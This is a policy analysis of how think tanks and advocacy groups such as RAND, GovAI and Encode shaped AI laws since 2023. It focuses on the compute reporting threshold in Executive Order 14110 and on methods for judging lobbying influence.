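# Policy outcomes won by AI safety organizations that do not build frontier models

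## Who the outside organizations are and how their influence is traced

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have started to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems and to set up public bodies that test them. The few companies that train these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, lobby over the rules. Advocacy groups, think tanks and academic researchers that do not train such systems have also lobbied. Many of these outside groups took up the subject because they worried that a very capable system could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape its operators' control. Some of their proposals are now law, but it is harder to tell whether their lobbying was the cause, since legislators had their own reasons and the companies sometimes wanted the same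 thing.

### Frontier models, FLOP and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The frontier moves every few months, which complicates drafting a statute because a court needs a fixed description of the models the law covers.

Most drafters have settled on counting the arithmetic used to train a model. Training takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which software uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. One such calculation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over all of training is the model's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, likens that total to the distance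 a car has traveled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, used a figure of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform that many.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. According to the article, thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, a regulator can check it afterwards, and training at that scale costs too much for universities and small companies to fall under the rule. But better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months, according to research the article cites, so a fixed threshold comes to exclude models as capable as those it once covered. There is also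 no agreed way to count compute. Most estimates cover only the final main training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for later refinement and for generating artificial training data.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It typically lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the precautions it will take if a model shows them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies wrote these documents voluntarily, and much of the debate over legislation since then has been about whether governments should require them to publish and follow one.

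### Campaign groups, think tanks and scientists

Campaign groups openly try to get particular measures passed or stopped. Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth organization when she was 15, six years before Qureshi (2026) interviewed her about its strategy. Encode now describes itself as a "small advocacy team", and its allies have included conservative family groups, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Secure AI Project, whose co-founders include Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside, concentrates on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Economic Security California Action has wider economic aims. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), by its director, Teri Olle, gives more space to the public computing cluster in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, than to the law's safety rules. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer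 Protection Committee listed all three groups as sponsors of the bill. In California, a bill's sponsors are organizations that help the legislator who introduces it to write it and campaign for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on emerging technologies, has put much of its effort into Congress.

Think tanks mostly supply analysis, definitions and expert testimony, and seldom run campaigns. RAND has advised the US military since the 1940s. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington institute for defense and foreign policy, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of the University of Oxford, and the Institute for Law & AI does legal research. Several of them have received grants from donors concerned about AI risk or sent staff into government,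 so it is harder to claim that they only offer advice.

Individual scientists bring credibility to this work. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind current AI, has advised governments and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Campaign groups draw on such credibility when they can. Encode, for example, reports in *What We Do* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton backed its court brief against OpenAI's restructuring.

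These people are not a bloc. In 2026, when the White House was considering government approval of AI models before release, Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, objected that many of the worst risks come from the use of models inside the companies, which a barrier to release would not address. Her comments appear in a news article that Encode reposted, in which Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, warned that early approval could make people less vigilant afterwards.

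### What counts as an outcome

This report counts three kinds of event as policy outcomes: a government adopts a text, a government founds an institution, or a measure that the outside organizations opposed fails. A hearing, a well-received paper or a bill that the governor vetoes is at most a step toward an outcome. Outside organizations visibly worked on seven such outcomes since 2023.

| Case | Kind of outcome | Dates |
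|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 (US) | Text adopted | President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Institution founded | The government launched it in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Institution founded | The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
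| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | Text adopted | The European Commission published it in July 2025 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | Hostile measure stopped | The US Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025; new attempts followed |
| SB 53 (California) | Text adopted | Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 |
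| RAISE Act (New York) | Text adopted | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 in return for changes that followed in 2026 |

Stopping a measure is usually easier than passing one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002, provides the best evidence. The researchers asked a random sample of lobbyists to name the issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years each. On six in ten, policy did not change at all. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of a lobbyist's success. The defeat of the moratorium left states with a power they already had, so it is weaker evidence of unusual influence than a new statute would be.

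The seven cases were also selected because they produced a result, so the table can't show how often AI safety advocacy succeeds. Baumgartner and colleagues drew their issues at random to avoid this bias.

### How political scientists measure influence

Interest-group scholars have worried for decades about how to measure influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, starts from the usual definition of influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. This definition is causal, so a group that gets what it wants by luck, without affecting the decision, has not had influence.

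One method, process tracing, follows a decision step by step, from what the group wanted and whom it met to how officials responded and what they decided. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, which relaunched European integration in the 1980s. As evidence, Cowles relied on the Round Table's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing. But closed-door meetings leave few records, and a researcher who insists on proof of every link will conclude that the group had no influence. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence.

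Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group asked for, without examining the process that led to it. This captures secret lobbying, because influence should show in the outcome whatever route it took. But it credits groups with things that would have happened anyway, and Dür expects it to overestimate influence. Researchers can also survey lobbyists and observers about who mattered, which measures reputation for influence. Dür recommends combining methods.

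Baumgartner and colleagues describe a difficulty that remains whichever method is used. They sorted everyone active on an issue into sides, meaning people who wanted the same result whether or not they worked together, and counted 2,221 advocates on 214 sides. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so counting wins does not show how much each member contributed. Government officials made up 41 percent of the advocates. Very few of the officials whom interviewees named were neutral, and most were already lobbying for a result they preferred.

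Money explained little in that study. Depending on the resource, the better-endowed side won between 45 and 56 percent of the time. Among the resources measured for a whole side, only allies in government, chiefly committee leaders and senior agency officials, were significantly correlated with success, and even those correlations were below 0.2. Small organizations can therefore matter. Citizen groups made up 15 percent of the organizations that entered the study through the original sample, which favored the busiest lobbyists, but 26 percent of the interest groups that participants named as major players. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, though it could protect its interests where groups were not in much conflict. A small advocacy team's win over large companies is therefore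 not an anomaly, and tracing it means finding the official who promoted the proposal inside government.

### Four tests

Cowles's three kinds of evidence turn readily into questions about any outcome, and the causal definition of influence supplies a fourth.

1. Did the proposal come first? A group cannot have caused a clause that officials had already drafted. Passing this test is cheap, though, because think tanks publish far more proposals than governments adopt. The search also has to reach back before the formal debate began. As Dür points out, a group that shapes a proposal early has no need to lobby later, and its influence is then easy to miss.

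2. Does the wording match? Agreement on a general idea such as transparency proves little, since many people hold it. An unusual number or an odd definition is much better evidence. Even a close match can mislead when both texts descend from a third. Secure AI Project itself, in a statement that Encode published, tied SB 53 to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the work of a group that the governor had convened.

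3. Did the authors have access to the drafters? Meetings, testimony and formal co-sponsorship all count. But legislators tend to open the door to people who already agree with them, and a full calendar may record an alliance in which nobody changed anybody's mind.

4. What would have happened without them? This is the question that matters most, and nobody can observe the answer. Investigators have to infer it from earlier attempts at the same law, from places where the group was absent, and from what officials had said before the group arrived.

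Professional evaluators of advocacy disagree about how to establish causation. BetterEvaluation's *Is there a "right" approach to establishing causation in advocacy evaluation?* reports that most of them advise asking whether a campaign contributed to a result, not how much of it the campaign caused, while others hold that only a valid comparison with what would otherwise have happened can establish cause. In *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane, Levine and colleagues favor a method that takes the first approach and needs no experiment. For a single statute, evaluators can usually answer only whether a campaign contributed, but that answer is not worth much unless they also consider what would have happened without the campaign.

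### The tests on an invented bill

In a hypothetical case, a campaign group publishes a model bill in October with three duties for any developer above a compute threshold: publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within five days, and hire an outside auditor every year. The following March, a state senator introduces a frontier AI bill containing all three. The version the governor signs no longer includes the audit requirement.

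In September, before the group wrote its model bill, a commission appointed by the governor had recommended publishing frameworks. The model bill still predates the senator's bill by five months. The senator's framework clause follows the commission's report, whereas her incident clause repeats the group's five-day deadline and unusual definition of an incident, neither of which appears in any earlier text. The group is a formal co-sponsor and met the senator's staff four times, so its access is easy to show. As for what would have happened without the group, the senator had promised a transparency bill a year before she met it, and a neighboring state with no such group passed a framework duty with no incident deadline.

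The group seems to have supplied the incident clause but probably not the law itself. It had the same access when it lost on the audit, so access alone was not enough.

Now add a fine. The group wanted a maximum of $20 million, the developers' trade association wanted none, and the law says $5 million. Measured by distance from what each side asked for, the association missed by $5 million and the group by $15 million, which makes the association look like the winner. That comparison ignores the reversion point, the policy that would apply if the bill failed. Assessments of lobbying success differ according to whether researchers take it into account, as *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) demonstrates. Write w for what a group wants, r for the reversion point and f for the final law. The group's gain is then

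|w − r| − |w − f|.

With no law there is no fine, so r is zero. The campaign group gains 20 − 15 = 5 and the association gains 0 − 5 = −5, which reverses their ranking.

The sum still does not show who changed the figure. If the senator had always meant to write in $5 million, that is the baseline for judging the group's influence, and the group gained nothing. If she had meant to write in $10 million and the association persuaded her to lower it, the association had influence even though it disliked the result. The group may also have had influence in that case, by keeping the figure from falling further.

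### Why winners and opponents both exaggerate

Advocacy groups have reason to claim credit for policy outcomes because they need to impress donors, members and recruits. Encode says that it "contributed key frameworks" to Executive Order 14110, and its staff biographies credit a co-executive director with helping to defeat the moratorium. On the day the governor signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action named itself, its two fellow sponsors and Senator Scott Wiener as the leaders of the campaign for the bill. Secure AI Project later endorsed Tom Steyer for governor, and his campaign's announcement, *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, described the group as the organization that sponsored SB 53 without mentioning the other two sponsors. These statements may all be accurate, but they don't show how much difference any of the groups made.

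Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that many groups will claim to be the decisive force behind a law, although no successful campaign is the work of one organization. They compared two very large American campaigns, for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010 but did not pass the cap, and they thought the difference might have been mostly luck.

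Public opinion is another rival explanation, and the winning organizations sometimes cite it themselves. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed SB 53 and cited large majorities of both parties in favor of AI safeguards. If voters wanted the law that much, legislators had a motive to pass it with or without the institute and its allies. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, published before the governor signed the bill, gave a modest explanation for its better prospects: it demanded less than SB 1047, it followed the recommendations of the governor's working group, and Anthropic had endorsed it.

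Opponents exaggerate a group's influence for a different reason. Dür notes that lobbyists may inflate a rival's influence to create a public backlash, and he found that each camp in European trade policy complained about the other's power. A company that dislikes an AI law benefits if people see the law as the project of a small donor-funded network rather than something voters asked for. Critics can then quote the group's own exaggerated claims as evidence.

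Officials like to appear independent, so they have reason to understate an outside group's influence, and a group that fears provoking a counter-lobby may keep quiet about what it did. Testimony is therefore most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a senator's aide concedes that a campaign group wrote a clause, or when a group admits that the clause was already in the draft. Documents dated before the outcome are better still, because the people writing them did not yet know whether they would want to overstate or understate the group's role.

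## How a compute reporting threshold entered Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the earliest of the seven outcomes, on October 30, 2023. Most of its more than 100 pages covered other matters, such as discrimination, immigration and copyright. AI safety organizations cared most about Section 4.2, a few pages that required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. RAND helped the White House with the order, though accounts differ on how much. One of its researchers had suggested the threshold of 10^26 operations to the Senate six weeks before the signing, though he was not the first to publish it.

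### What developers had to report

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting requirements.

One of the order's reporting requirements applied to any company that was developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". A foundation model, like those behind ChatGPT, learns from a broad mass of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The order defined a dual-use one as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and performing well, or being easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,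 enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Adding safeguards for users did not exempt a model from the definition.

Such a company had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, which deliberately try to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of whatever testing it had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

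The other duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a big enough computing cluster, a large group of connected machines on which developers train models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Neither duty restricted what a company could train or release.

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that hasn't been trained yet. The order therefore required Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Three interim thresholds applied until Commerce set those conditions.

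| Subject | Interim limit |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI |

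Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The interim test again combined 10^26 operations with the cluster limit.

Biden based the domestic reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct private industry for national defense, and the cloud rules on a second emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The day after the signing, the newsletter Understanding AI, in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, doubted that large language models were obviously an emergency, but noted that presidents had recently stretched the Defense Production Act to domestic problems. Donald Trump had used it for masks and ventilators in 2020, and Biden for baby formula in 2022. Congress was not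 close to passing an AI law, so using existing powers was the quick way to get a rule. It also let the next president cancel the rule with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

When Biden signed the order, the most capable model on the market was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the newsletter Understanding AI gave the rumored figure as about 2 × 10^25 operations, one-fifth of the order's general reporting threshold. The newsletter's writer knew of no released model above the threshold, so at first it mattered only for models still in training or planning.

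The cluster limit fits the model limit closely. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations a second would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, to train a model up to the threshold. Real training runs use only part of the hardware's theoretical speed. At 40 percent, the job takes about 29 days. A company whose cluster was just large enough to report could therefore train a reportable model in about a month.

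Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed Nvidia H100 chips, which perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, running at 40 percent efficiency and renting for $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then does 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $104 million. With the older A100 chip he got $119 million before that allowance, which would bring it to roughly $178 million. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run.

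These are 2024 prices, and the same number of operations costs less as chips improve. Halving the assumed efficiency from 40 to 20 percent would double the cost.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. On Clark's assumptions, that much computation costs about $104,000, and a cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform it in 17 minutes. A well-funded university laboratory could reach this threshold, although supporters of compute thresholds usually argue that only rich companies will ever reach them.

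### Who had called for reporting before the order

By the summer of 2023, many people, including some who ran AI companies, wanted governments to track very large training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which has a co-author at RAND, collects the early proposals. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a certain capability level. Six days later, OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or "resources like compute" as a starting point for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Microsoft followed on May 25 with a plan that included advance notice of large training runs, and it thought a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to cover.

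*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the fullest version of the proposal. It argued that a few of the most capable models posed a special problem for regulators because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, developers could not reliably prevent misuse after release, and a model could spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The paper called for a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses. It suggested starting with models trained on "some very large amount of computational resources". It acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough for a regulation, but an appendix described the simple approach of covering any foundation model whose training took more than some amount of computing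 power, "for example, 10^26 FLOP".

The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at two think tanks, GovAI and CNAS, but staff at AI companies also helped write the paper. Of its 24 listed authors, four gave an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, the research arm of a model developer. Another contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six main contributors, who were listed first, were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The proposal therefore came from a community in which company staff and think-tank researchers wrote together. This doesn't show that the companies agreed with it, since the paper stated that authorship did not imply endorsement by anyone's employer.

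Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and one of the OpenAI-affiliated authors, also published, with colleagues, a call that month for national registries of large models, with a size threshold that could be set in parameters or training compute.

On July 21, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI covering areas such as security testing and cybersecurity. Eight more companies joined in September. As Understanding AI pointed out, the developers most likely to cross the 10^26 threshold had therefore already promised to test their models before deployment. The order turned part of this voluntary arrangement into a legal duty to report test results to the government. Administration officials were already working on testing and security before RAND's researcher went to the Senate.

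### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified at a Senate hearing on September 19, 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. According to the hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), he had been an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a director at the National Security Council. The two senators who ran the hearing were receptive. Maggie Hassan, the Democratic chair, said that Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks than to other dangers of AI, and Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, described himself as more terrified than hopeful about the technology.

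In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made four recommendations about AI and two about gene synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. He feared that gene synthesis could help someone start a pandemic.

| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in the order |
|---|---|
| Clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips: owners report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second. Cloud providers would report foreign customers who train large models. No duty to secure the cluster |
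| Developers of powerful models, for example those above 10^26 operations, keep them secure against theft and leaks | Developers above 10^26 operations report what security measures they take |
| Independent assessment before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe model | Developers report the results of red-team tests. Section 4.2 gives nobody the power to hold back a model |
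| A safe harbor in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | None in Section 4.2 |
| Gene-synthesis firms check who their customers are | First steps toward oversight of biology laboratories |
| Mandatory screening of synthesized genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | First steps toward guidelines for screening out dangerous requests |

The topics overlap a good deal, and both texts use the figure of 10^26, but they attach it to different duties. Alstott wanted developers above that threshold to protect their models, and he gave the figure as an example, "several times larger than any AI system made before". The order only required them to describe what protection they had. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also notes that the order mandated reporting on security but no specific measures.

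The cluster limits differ too. At Clark's figure of 2 × 10^15 operations a second per H100, Alstott's 10,000 chips come to 2 × 10^19, a fifth of the order's limit of 10^20. The order also counted only machines in a single data center, so an owner who split enough chips to reach the limit between two data centers might not have had to report them.

The order mainly left out the proposals' enforcement powers. Alstott had proposed outside assessors who could stop a release, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed supervisory authorities that could punish non-compliance. Section 4.2 kept only the demand for information. Officials may have thought they could not do more without Congress, or they may not have wanted to, and the published text doesn't show which.

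### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relayed the article's main claims in a September 13, 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before the signing, that RAND was helping to draft the order.

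RAND and its critics agree that RAND helped with the text of the order, but they disagree about how much. RAND presents itself as nonpartisan and had little to gain from admitting that it helped write a president's order, so its admission is good evidence that it did help. Its description of that help as initial recommendations is weaker evidence, because its nonpartisan image also gave it a reason to understate its role.

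Cruz went much further. He wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. At most, it matched them in subject matter, and Section 4.2 does not address the safe harbor. He also presented the order as a scheme to control speech and RAND as a past participant in censorship. Section 4.2 gives little support to that reading. Anderljung and colleagues had included highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation in their list of dangerous abilities, but the order's list of examples left it out and kept weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The duty to report tests of a model's influence on "real or virtual events" is vague enough to worry a suspicious reader, but the other items in that list concern pathogens, software exploits and self-replication.

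Cruz also wrote in the letter that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on such risks. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 and mentions earlier support in April. If Cruz's total is right, the April support came to about $5.5 million. Matheny could spend the October gift at his discretion, and he divided it among initiatives including a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a research center on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

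Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Good Ventures, which belongs to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy is a separate organization, but the personal links he pointed to were real. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The October gift arrived in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for the September testimony, although RAND may have known it was coming. The April support came before the testimony. Neither grant was for the executive order, so they show that a donor worried about AI risk helped RAND build up its staff and research, but not that the donor chose any words in Section 4.2. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which covers Buchanan's and Matheny's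 ties to another donor-funded think tank, includes a similar caution.

### Who proposed reporting and who chose the number

Company executives, academics and think-tank researchers all published versions of the reporting idea between May and September 2023, before the order, so publishing early doesn't single out any of them as its source. The 10^26 figure was also public before the order. Anderljung and colleagues gave it as an example in July and Alstott gave it in his September testimony, so he may have taken it from their paper. The published record doesn't show when the White House settled on its figure. By mid-September officials may already have had a draft containing 10^26, and Alstott may have known about it or helped write it. In that case, the White House wouldn't have taken the figure from his testimony.

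The order's wording points to the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues listed the evasion of human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order has the same phrase with "or" in place of "and". The first item on each list concerns non-experts who "design" and "synthesize" weapons. Two groups are unlikely to have chosen such similar phrasing independently, so whoever drafted the definition probably had the paper, or something derived from it, at hand. The similar language about training on broad data with self-supervision is much weaker evidence, because Anderljung and colleagues took their definition of a foundation model from earlier academic work that the drafters could also have read.

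The matching number is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because the July paper also offered 10^26 as an example and officials could have reached it without either. GPT-4 was rumored to have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, so an official who relied on that rumor and wanted a round power of ten above every existing model would have chosen 10^26. Other thresholds were possible. The EU later set its own at 10^25, which on Clark's assumptions costs about $10 million to reach and which he expected to cover far more companies. With the threshold at 10^26, no developer had to report a model already on sale.

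The other interim limits would be better evidence of authorship. Alstott's testimony doesn't include the 10^23 limit for biological models, the 10^20 limit for clusters, or anything like the condition about links of over 100 gigabits a second. These details are unusual enough that an earlier memo containing all of them would come close to identifying the author.

RAND clearly had access. Alstott had worked in the White House, RAND acknowledged that it helped, and Politico reported that RAND staff handed over written drafts. These documents contain no comparable evidence for the other outside organizations that had called for reporting. GovAI's researchers had the earlier and fuller proposal, and the order contains wording from their paper, but that does not show who brought it there. It could have been a GovAI researcher, a RAND drafter who knew the paper, an OpenAI employee or an official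 who had read it independently.

The order might have included a reporting threshold even without RAND, because some White House staff already believed that computing power was the key to AI. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, recalled reaching that view between 2018 and 2020 and spending 2021 and 2022 working with like-minded colleagues to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He did not need a think tank to tell him in 2023 that training compute mattered. He gave this account in late 2025 and is proud of his record, but the export controls are documented and came a year before the order. The developers' statements in May and their commitments in July also suggest that the largest companies would have put up little resistance to a reporting duty.

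Understanding AI called the order a triumph for people who thought AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade, and noted that a year earlier hardly anyone in Washington had taken that danger seriously. Export controls are meant to hold back a rival country, whereas red-team results on self-replication address a worry that AI safety researchers had spent years developing. Without those researchers, the government might well have still issued an order based on compute, but it would probably have required developers to report different information.

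RAND therefore very likely contributed to Section 4.2, and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues very likely shaped its definition of a dangerous model. Too many people had proposed reporting requirements, including some at OpenAI and Microsoft, to credit the general idea to either RAND or the paper. Who chose 10^26 for the order is undocumented, although the figure had been in print since July. The order gives no reason for the figure, and neither RAND's reply nor the Politico account, as Cruz relayed them, attributes it to anyone. Cruz gave Matheny until September 27, 2024, to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A full answer, or the drafts of the order, could show whether the drafters took the figure from the July paper, took it from RAND or calculated it themselves.

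## What became of the 10^26 threshold after the order was revoked

Section 4.2 had legal force for less than 15 months, and in that time its general threshold of 10^26 may not have covered any publicly available model. California legislators were using the figure before President Trump revoked the order, and New York and Utah legislators began using it afterwards.

### The survey and the proposed quarterly rule

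The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, collected the first reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who described it as a requirement to tell the government about every new large language model and to share the safety results. She did not say what the government might do with the information.

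In September 2024, BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting quarterly. A company would email the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped this kind of work would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. BIS expected the reporting to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

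The proposal also settled some details that the order had left open. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the pair as one. It raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and left biological models to a separate survey. Its definition of training covered both the main run and fine-tuning, the further training that follows.

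Because the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, BIS had to justify all this as a matter of military supply. It argued that makers of weapons and cybersecurity products would need to build these models into their work, so the government had to know who was developing the models and how reliable they were. BIS even wanted the results of tests for self-replication, a long-standing concern of AI safety researchers, partly to decide "whether investments in the defense industrial base are needed".

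On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that companies had notified Commerce of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. The fact sheet was meant to impress, but the drier BIS notice also refers to companies that had completed the survey. The fact sheet names no company or model, and its passage on the reports mentions no resulting action.

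The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish companies' answers to such surveys unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense, so it is hard to find out which models the companies reported. In *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) requested the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic under the Freedom of Information Act, but the request went to NIST, and a different part of the department ran the survey.

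Few companies had much to report about finished models. In its September notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it thought the model threshold lay above "all or virtually all models in use". According to estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, the first published model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. xAI was probably training Grok-3 while the order still applied, and if so, should have reported it. The red-team results that companies sent in 2024 probably concerned models still in training, or smaller models whose developers were planning bigger ones. The cluster threshold was easier to reach. By Clark's figure for the H100 chip, about 50,000 of them in one data center reach the limit of 10^20 operations a second.

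### Which order revoked it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The OECD's database of national AI policies (2026) instead attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179 and dates that order to January 20. Trump signed it on January 23. Biden's order is item (ggg) in Executive Order 14148's list of 78 revoked actions, between orders on COVID-19 and West Bank sanctions. In the statement of purpose, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

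Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, according to Trump's letter of March 17, 2025, to the Speaker of the House. The White House's later *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", but it probably caused the confusion about which order revoked it, since it also announces that it revokes "certain existing AI policies and directives".

Executive Order 14179 directed three of the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, and directed the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The quarterly rule was still only a proposal. After the election, the law firm Covington & Burling had predicted that the new administration would probably halt it.

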